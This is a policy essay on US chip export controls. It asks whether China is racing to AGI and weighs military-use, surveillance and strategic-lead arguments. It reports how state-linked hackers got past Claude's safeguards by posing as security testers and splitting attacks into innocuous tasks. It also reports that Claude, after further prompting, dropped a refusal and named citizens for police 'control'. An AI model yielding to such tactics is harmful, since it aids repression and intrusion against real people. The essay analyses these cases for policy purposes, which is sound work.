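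The leadership's tone has changed a little. In January Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), but put it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), delivered at the Shanghai conference in July, is the fullest statement. In it Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, called it a new engine of economic growth, praised the AI Plus Initiative and said AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity". None of the speech's four proposals is about reaching AGI, though a speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of the leadership's priorities.

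DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* offers slight evidence the other way. In it, Rebecca Arcesati notes that Xi referred to "loss of control", the first time he is known to have done so about AI specifically. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that anyone who worries about such risks must also believe in very powerful AI. That is reasonable, but a leader can take powerful AI seriously without wanting to be first to build it. Arcesati also doubts that China's leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers.

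In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, almost all of them American. The announcement could plausibly have frightened Beijing into a race to AGI. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected the first Chinese reactions, and the technology press was grudgingly respectful. Some writers feared that Chinese companies would fall behind for good once American ones stopped selling their best models. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC complained that Chinese security firms would have to find and fix the same flaws on their own.

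By August, officials in Beijing were also worried that the United States could use models like Mythos against China, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. Nobody has reported a crash programme in response, and Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 in July without visible interference from regulators. But governments can take longer than this to change their plans, and a programme begun in August might not be visible yet. The reaction fits a country that would race to AGI under some conditions and has now been alarmed at least as well as it fits one with no interest in frontier AI.

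The September talk of "superintelligence" is no evidence that Xi has set it as a goal. President Trump had announced "Super Intelligence" as the new official name for AI at the United Nations just before Xi's state visit (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). Afterwards Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026)), and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Both statements come from the American side and concern only the name.

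By ChinaTalk's test, investors have moved considerably closer to the Believer's view. The government has moved slightly towards it in its wording and hardly at all in how it allocates resources. The Skeptic still has the better case about the leadership, but by a smaller margin than in 2025.

### Chan's parallel races

Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen many industries at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives the same account for general readers and describes Chinese companies as racing hard in efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

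Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. One method, called mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 5% of them at a time needs about 100 billion operations per token instead of 2 trillion. Another method, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, so it fits on fewer chips. American companies use both methods, but Chinese companies depend on them more. Some Chinese companies have also used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chan thinks distillation explains some of their progress, but not most of it.

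Adoption means getting as many people as possible to use Chinese models, mainly by giving them away. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb runs its customer-service agent largely on Alibaba's Qwen. *Two Loops* (2026), by USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models built from Qwen. It argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users, and that open models therefore give China another path to leadership in AI despite its shortage of compute.

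Physical integration covers robots, self-driving cars, delivery drones and phones that can operate their own apps. China already makes most of the parts, and one Chinese company, Unitree, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China has obvious uses for robots because its population is ageing and it has fewer workers every year.

Chan attributes the pattern to necessity and policy. Companies turned to efficiency because they lacked chips and capital, while the government pushed them towards factories and robots. This account fits Chinese companies' behaviour better than either simple model does. It is less useful for predicting what China would do with more chips, which depends on how much of the pattern comes from necessity.

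### Telling a racer from a country short of chips

A country short of chips would appear to put adoption first whatever its goals, getting more out of small models and promoting its robots. The shortage also explains some of the spending gap, since Alibaba cannot spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell it. The chip shortage may have shaped what Chinese scientists believe, too. Qian suggests that people without much compute have a strong incentive to develop theories of AGI in which compute is not decisive.

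Beijing did not pursue AGI before October 2022, even though Chinese companies could then buy any chip they could afford. But Washington did not pursue AGI then either, and ChatGPT did not yet exist, so this is weak evidence of what either government would do now.

Choices that the shortage did not force are better evidence. In the clearest case, the Trump administration opened the way to H200 chip sales to China, and Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI in two or three years, and thought everything depended on getting there first, would surely have bought every H200 it could.

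The H200 decision is good evidence against a sprint to AGI but poor evidence against a long race. Suppose again that the probability that China is a determined racer starts at an invented 0.3, and that a government of any other kind would restrict imports half the time. If a racer would do so only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.15. But a patient racer might restrict imports to protect Huawei because it expected a 15-year contest and did not trust Washington to keep selling chips. If it would do so 40% of the time, the probability falls only to about 0.26.

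Releasing open-weight models is another choice that a lack of chips does not force on China. A state that believed AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage would not let its companies give their best work to the Americans for free, except perhaps while its models were well behind, when releasing them gave away little and won users. Openness gives away more as Chinese models approach the frontier. In July 2026, the authorities were considering export restrictions on the most advanced Chinese models, according to reports cited by Graylin and colleagues. On their own, such restrictions would be only a weak sign that China is racing to AGI, because a government afraid of hackers would want them too.

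How China allocates the chips it already has should be the most direct test of whether it is racing to AGI. According to ChinaTalk, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but companies and local governments spread them thinly over many small sites and left many underused. TechRadar also reports that national data centres have idle capacity, which the authorities have begun to sell off. The Skeptic blamed a lack of belief in AGI. But part of the explanation is that many of the chips were not good enough for frontier training, which Graylin and colleagues say still relies largely on Nvidia chips in other countries. A state determined to build AGI would probably have pooled its chips anyway, but pooling bad chips is hard, so their dispersal is weaker evidence against a race than it first appears.

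China could also have a secret AGI project. It kept its nuclear weapons programme secret for years, and in *China's Mythos Moment* Irene Zhang argues that a frontier model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. No outsider has a confident estimate of how much AI compute China has, and satellites can find a data centre but can't show which chips are in it. Researchers are harder to hide, since China has few who could lead such a project and most of them know each other. Zhang put a 45% chance on Beijing keeping the first Chinese model as powerful as Mythos inside the government, while three colleagues put it between 10% and 20%. Doing so would show that the security services had won an argument with the economic ministries, but not that China had raced to build the model.

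It should become easier to tell whether China is racing to AGI as Chinese chips become less scarce. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, plans to make 500,000 of its own. If Beijing told Alibaba and Tencent to give up their share so that DeepSeek could train one enormous model, that would be strong evidence of a race. If the chips went to cloud companies that rent them to car makers and hospitals, it would be hard to argue that China wants to race and is held back only by a chip shortage.

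## Military use, repression and hacking as reasons to restrict chips

Supporters of chip controls can argue from how China's army, police and intelligence services would use AI, without settling whether the US and China are in a race. This argument rests on three premises: that these services do serious harm with AI, that they need many advanced chips to do it, and that refusing to sell the chips would reduce the harm enough to outweigh the burden on everyone else in China who wants them. Most of the published evidence concerns the first premise, while Nvidia has mainly disputed the second.

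### The reasons given in October 2022

The US government relied on this argument when it introduced the controls in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote in the rule that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It added that supercomputers were helping China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that China was using AI to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but did not cite a race to AGI as a reason for the controls.

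The bureau set a presumption of refusal for most applications to sell the chips to anyone in China, although those reasons would seem to call for a ban only on sales to the army, the police and the weapons laboratories. It justified the wider restriction by pointing to military-civil fusion. Existing limits on Americans who help foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the American knew what the work was for, and the bureau argued that fusion made this harder to know. It therefore required Americans to get a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even if they could not tell where the chips would end up.

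### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop AI, as Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under military-civil fusion, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) looks to commercial companies and universities for what the conglomerates can't supply.

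CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, roughly as one would expect without any fusion. But among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, newer commercial suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes. Some of the research institutes had no well-documented links to the defence sector.

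An American exporter applying for a licence could easily look up the biggest winners. Distinguishability is low because the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract each are much harder to screen, as is a company that will win its first contract next year. The full list of winners is more than twice as long as the American list of Chinese entries restricted for military end use, as it stood in March 2025 by Kot's count.

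### What the armed forces are asking for

Chinese doctrine divides the modernisation of the PLA into three stages. Mechanisation introduced modern machinery, "informatization" networks and data, and "intelligentization" now adds AI. The PLA hopes to win by paralysing an enemy's sensors, communications and command posts, and wants AI to help it find the weak points in these systems and make decisions faster. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. An article in the PLA's newspaper, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), called future air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized".

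Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, the documents in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought help with tracking ships and submarines, interfering with satellite signals and making deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but they don't show whether anyone delivered a working system.

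DeepSeek's models soon appeared in these documents. McFaul and Bresnick's follow-up article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes requests for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, another for "psychological attack" and propaganda, and a cyber training range in Anhui that had to work with DeepSeek. Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in one, according to The Jerusalem Post. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counts dozens of DeepSeek tenders over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. It also describes complaints from PLA researchers that the models sometimes gave unstable answers and assigned targets too aggressively.

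*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a researcher in China who used the company's commercial Claude models to build about 16 software modules for jamming and suppressing air defences. Anthropic links the researcher to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked targets and assigned aircraft to jam them. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and Patriot missile batteries. Anthropic found no sign that the PLA had put the software into service.

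### Surveillance and repression

China has spent more on internal security than on defence for several years, according to Probasco and colleagues. Surveillance has gone furthest in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. The authorities there use facial recognition, biometric databases and phone monitoring. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter chip controls, argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also warns about China's exports of surveillance technology.

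Anthropic's threat report has examples of this beginning to happen. A religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong. In another case, Claude at first refused to write a police "stability maintenance" report, but after further prompting produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them to inform on Uyghur fighters.

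Anthropic is the only source for these cases, and it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for restrictions on them. Its account is still fairly credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as its safeguards' failure to stop a police operation over many sessions. The cases were also selected as the most notable ones, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is. Cheung and Lau found that police use of DeepSeek was mostly at the pilot stage in 2025 and officers used it largely to draft documents.

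Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). Cheaper surveillance is still a serious harm, because a police force that can investigate ten times as many people will probably investigate some it would once have ignored.

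### Hacking

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and copies of Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

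The group attacked about 30 organisations but broke into only a handful. Claude's output also listed passwords as working when they were not, so the hackers had to check everything. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had no evidence for the accusation, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

A 2026 case involved more skill but a weaker connection to the state. Hackers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates, ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The hackers scouted foreign governments, but their hands-on break-ins were only against victims inside China. One was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, which hints at a state connection,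 but Anthropic did not attribute the group to the government.

Models better than any these hackers had are a greater worry. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to a tool for finding and combining software flaws. Defenders would have had no warning and no comparable tool.

### How many chips these uses need

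Nvidia argues that the Chinese military can do all this without American chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in 2025 that China's army would not build on American technology, just as America's would not build on Chinese technology. "They simply can't rely on it," he told CNN, according to Tom's Hardware, because Washington could cut it off at any time. In January 2026 John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek improve models that the PLA later used. The company replied that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

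The PLA is evidently willing to rely on American technology for some of its research. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, which were already under export control. Another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

But the same documents support Nvidia on quantity. Sixteen H100s are about 2% of the number that would trigger the remote-access rule of November 2026. The laboratory wanted them for work with two open-weight models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July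 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. This counts only purchases in public contracts. Secret programmes may use far more, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the full scale of the PLA's use.

Many of the systems also work on other hardware. A drone has to carry its own processor, so its designers want small models. One of the PLA's larger suppliers of DeepSeek systems builds them mainly on Huawei chips. Cheung and Lau quote military researchers who praise DeepSeek because it needs less computing power. Beijing built much of the surveillance system in Xinjiang before the 2022 controls and before ChatGPT, using cameras, databases and many police.

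The number of chips needed for automated surveillance depends on how many people the state wants to watch. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI investigation of one person takes a million tokens on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a little over eight minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. One chip could do about 5,000 investigations a month, so investigating all 1.4 billion people in China every month would take about 270,000 chips. The real numbers would be higher, since chips are less efficient when they generate text one token at a time, but they would still be proportional to the number of people investigated. A government would need as many chips as a major AI company to investigate the whole population, but following known dissidents takes so few that no control will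 keep a government from getting them.

Supporters of the controls can better answer Nvidia by counting the chips that trained the model as well as those that run it. The PLA can run DeepSeek's model on a few chips only because the company first trained it on thousands, many of them American designs. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial companies build China's best models and the PLA then adopts them, so slowing the companies also slows the PLA. The delay matters most for hacking, where a better model can find software flaws that a weaker one misses.

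The Claude cases complicate this reply because the people involved used an American model over the internet and needed no chips in China. Chip controls could not have stopped them, though better checks on Anthropic's customers might have. Klein told Axios that some actors move to open-source models when Anthropic makes their work too difficult. The quality of those models depends partly on how much compute Chinese developers have, so chip controls could limit how capable these alternatives are. But none of the surveillance cases needed Anthropic's most powerful models, and a model a year behind would probably be good enough for most of that work.

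### Limits on end users or on the whole country

The third premise, that denying China chips hurts its army and police more than everyone else, is the weakest if the concern is the chips the army and police use themselves. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Suppose the army and police want 50,000 of them, about 1%, and a ban removes half the national supply. The government could still give them every chip they asked for, and hospitals, carmakers and start-ups would absorb the whole loss. Kot quotes an analyst who expected the economic cost of the 2022 rules to be "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns behind them.

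Someone concerned mainly with these direct uses should therefore prefer limits on end users. The United States would sell to a hospital chain but refuse the PLA, the police and their suppliers, and would inspect buyers and track the chips afterwards, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. Some chips would still reach prohibited users, because a batch of 16 is easy to hide and buyers can conceal military ties, as the universities in the C4ADS study did while using their academic status to justify imports. But those universities got their chips while the country-wide controls were in force, so a broad ban doesn't stop all such purchases either. End-user limits would work best against large purchases, such as the hundreds of thousands of chips that mass automated surveillance might need, because a buyer on that scale is hard to disguise.

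The race model leads to a different control. In the CSIS paper, Barath Harithas argues that the controls are meant to keep the US ahead on the way to AGI, and that the important question is whether China can gather enough compute for at least one company to match the American leaders. On that view, an honest commercial buyer such as Alibaba is as much a problem as the army, and checking end users achieves very little.

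McFaul and Bresnick's argument about training also supports country-wide limits, but it starts from the PLA and doesn't depend on the US and China being in an AI race. No licence condition can stop an army from downloading an open-weight model, so the only way to weaken the model is to restrict the company that trains it. The policy therefore affects the army by holding back civilian developers. The number of PLA requests for DeepSeek can't establish whether that is justified. Anyone who defends a country-wide ban on military grounds has to show that it delays the PLA long enough, and that the delay matters enough on the battlefield or in a cyberattack, to justify holding back the rest of China's AI industry.

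## The argument that denying chips preserves a safe lead

Supporters of the lead argument think that denying China chips preserves an American lead in AI and that this lead makes the world safer. This gives them a reason to hold back all of China's AI companies, including those that never sell to the army or the police. The argument began as one about chips in general and took its present form when people who expected AGI soon adopted it.

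### From Sullivan's speech to Amodei's "entente"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made an early version of this argument in September 2022, three weeks before the first controls. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan rejected that policy for advanced logic and memory chips, where he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022), because so much else depends on computing, from scientific research to military modernisation. He did not mention AGI. He also said that controls on Russia had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers, which he took as evidence that such measures could weaken an adversary's forces over time.

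In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares this advantage to the one an American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated researchers could fit decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be just as one-sided. He adds that even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that was behind, if the leading country could find its submarines and shoot down its missiles.

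Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. He argued that a project only two months ahead would have to rush, but one two years ahead could, for example, delay for six months to check that it could control its systems. In his account, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

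He praised the chip controls but did not rely on them. He thought China could probably make good enough chips with its older equipment, and could build power stations faster than the United States. He was more worried that Chinese spies would steal American algorithms or finished models.

Chips were central to the "entente" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in October 2024. This alliance of democracies would stay ahead in AI partly by limiting its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would isolate its worst adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, quotes the plan in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025).

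Three months later, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the United States and China would both have such AI if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might use it to build still better AI and make their lead permanent. He said he wanted to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the medical and economic benefits of AI.

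### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Amodei's company, Anthropic, made the argument at length in a May 2026 policy paper. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that the US government could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform the economy.

In Anthropic's first scenario, the US government has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and their lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair weaknesses in their software and set international norms for AI, and the US has more leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

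In the second scenario, the US government has left the gaps open or loosened the controls. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation have kept Chinese companies only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, which more than makes up for its slightly weaker models. Its hackers get further into critical infrastructure, and its cheap data centres win customers in poorer countries.

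Anthropic's two scenarios omit the cases that would separate the effect of chip controls from other causes. China might catch up despite tighter US controls, or the United States might sell it the chips and stay ahead because American companies have far more money. The scenarios therefore illustrate what Anthropic hopes for and fears, but they aren't evidence that chip policy determines which one occurs.

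Anthropic asks for tighter controls on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement. It wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and to let American companies share information about it. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now covers much of what it asked for on foreign data centres. All these policies would help Anthropic's business by weakening its Chinese competitors or increasing demand for American AI.

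### The five premises

Sullivan's version of the argument needed little more than the belief that advanced chips are useful to a rival. The later version needs five premises:

1. Powerful AI is near and gives a great advantage to whoever has it first.
2. Compute decides who that will be.
3. With enough chips, China would match or pass the United States and would use AI harmfully.
4. The leader can spend its lead on safety or turn it into leverage.
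5. Restricting chips does not provoke something worse.

Two premises raise empirical questions that need a detailed look at chips and models: whether compute is decisive, and how far the controls limit China's supply. The other four depend more on judgements about governments and what advanced AI will be like.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, disputes the idea that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society, he argues that AI improves continuously, with no point at which one country becomes all-powerful, and that rivals soon copy each advance. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or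 three months while the United States was tightening its export controls.

Graylin also doubts that militaries could use a lead before it disappeared. The US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. According to reports he cites, American planners prepared recent operations against Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. A military that takes that long to field a model gains nothing from an 18-month lead over one that fields its models immediately. The United States could avoid the delay by attacking China with untested systems, but Graylin expects China's retaliation would be devastating even if the attack succeeded.

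Supporters of the controls reply that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help build its own successor. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so Anthropic expects a lead to grow. Graylin's point about slow armies can also support the case for a larger lead. If the American army takes 20 months to field a model and the Chinese army takes a few weeks, the United States needs a long lead just to stay level.

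The claim that a lead of a year or two would bring total dominance is speculative. The US nuclear monopoly lasted longer than the lead Anthropic wants, but it did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against an attacker with superintelligence. They also warn that the first country to reach superintelligence might lose control of it, and then neither side would have won. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to US security interests.

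Better evidence supports a smaller claim, that being first by a few months is useful. Anthropic gave the makers of the Firefox browser early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 they fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Graylin notes that a publicly available OpenAI model soon matched Mythos on security tests. But the bugs stay fixed after the lead is gone, so a short head start can give defenders a lasting benefit. That is a reason to want a lead, though a far weaker one than Aschenbrenner's.

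### What China would do with more chips

Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have the talent to match American ones and lack only compute. Amodei thinks China could pull ahead even if its models only matched American ones, because it could direct more people and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base.

The evidence that China's leaders put AI adoption first, including their limits on H200 imports, counts against the argument that denying chips preserves a safe lead. If Chinese companies could buy more chips, many of those chips would go to recommender systems, factories and hospitals, and China might still be behind at the frontier.

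Supporters of the argument reply that leaders can change their minds. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it has yet to "wake up" to AGI. He relies on the party's record of repression and expects it to mobilise, as it has for other industries, once it sees what AI can do. Chinese companies could also reach the frontier even if the party isn't racing to get there. DeepSeek is trying to build AGI for its own reasons, and the state could take over whatever the company builds.

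The harm could also come from carelessness. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. When a US government centre tested models using a common trick to get around their safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also release many of their models as open-weight, so users can remove the safeguards. More chips would make such models more capable even if their developers meant well.

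Some critics object to the assumption that AI is in better hands in a democracy. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, ridicules the idea that good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and points to Trump's use of military force abroad. Aschenbrenner says he favours democracies because he does not know what the right values are and thinks free societies are better at correcting their mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on American leaders being virtuous. It is a good reason to fear a permanent Chinese lead, but an American government that used superintelligence to escape elections and courts would also lose the ability to correct its mistakes.

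### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A lead improves safety only if the country that has it is willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would want to. The Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" its goal and, in their view, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for an AI slowdown. He proposed in his essay that companies should first accept outside safety assessments, then the leading companies in democracies should agree on common standards, and eventually governments with different political systems should coordinate. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also used the essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment.

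President Trump dismissed the push for an AI slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that AI needed some slowing or supervision, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The article also reports that David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for Trump, said OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous.

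Sacks's remark exposes a gap in the argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another than China is supposed to be to any of them. A company with an 18-month lead over DeepSeek and a two-month lead over its nearest American rival can slow down for only two months before that rival catches up. To use more of the lead over China, the American companies would have to slow down together, which probably requires the government to organise or at least allow it.

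Amodei's essay would also have democracies slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and the government insists on a margin of at least 12. It can then spend six months on safety, the length of delay Aschenbrenner had in mind. If it is only three months ahead, it cannot slow down at all. A government that followed Sullivan and wanted as large a lead as possible would never slow down, however far ahead it was.

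Each month of slowdown might shorten the lead by less than a month, because Chinese companies that use distillation would have fewer new American models to learn from and would slow down too. But Amodei has not relaxed his condition. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, he said in December that he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

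The best defence of the premise is that a lead gives a government the option to slow down. A president can do so more easily with a two-year lead than with a two-month one, and the next president may care more about safety than Trump does. That makes a lead worth having, but the chance that no government will use it reduces its value. If there is a one in four chance that a government uses it, a lead that allows six months of extra safety work yields a month and a half on average.

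The alternative is to use the lead as leverage. Anthropic argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if it is well behind, and Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it knows it can't win. Triolo thinks anyone who expects this is in for a "rude awakening" about how superpowers behave. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the September essay by calling Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and Hsiao reports that Chinese state media treated the proposed slowdown as a plan to contain China. Beijing had little reason to read it any other way, since the plan would have preserved America's lead and denied China chips. But Beijing was reacting to one company's proposal when China was only months behind, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer from the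 American government if it were years behind.

### What China might do before the lead was complete

If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, then China's best chance to prevent that is to act early. Aschenbrenner recognises this and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, because each side will have only a short time to disable the other's data centres before one gets too far ahead. He would offer China his deal partly to avoid a last-ditch attack, but he would do so when it was clear that the United States would win. By then, Beijing would already have had its strongest reason to attack.

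Triolo argues that uncertainty alone could be enough to provoke Beijing. If it believed American companies were close to AGI, it might consider attacking their data centres by hacking or by force. It might also move against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips those companies use. Seizing or blockading Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an AGI project in its last few months, because it would not switch off the data centres the United States had already built. It would do far more damage to an American lead that still needed years of new chips.

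Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that a state would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extremely dangerous. They still think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

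Sullivan has since answered the general worry about provocation. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. He thinks this could work even with very powerful AI. The first years of the controls partly support him, since China responded with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths rather than force. But during those years, few people in either government thought a decisive lead was close.

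Supporters of the lead argument can't easily hold both that a lead would be decisive and that China would tolerate it. The more convincing they find Aschenbrenner's account of the military stakes, the more they should fear a Chinese attack. Those who expect only a modest advantage have less reason to fear an attack, but they also have less to gain from the controls. Anthropic seems to take the modest view when it says that the competition has no finish line. Yet a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 is about the size that Aschenbrenner thinks would give a military advantage as one-sided as the one in the Gulf War. Chinese officials can read both accounts, and may see such a lead as decisive.

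The controls are more likely to provoke China in a milder way, by pushing it to build its own chip industry faster. Graylin says this is already happening. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, so it would have tried to become self-sufficient anyway. How much a faster buildup matters depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

### Two years or fifteen

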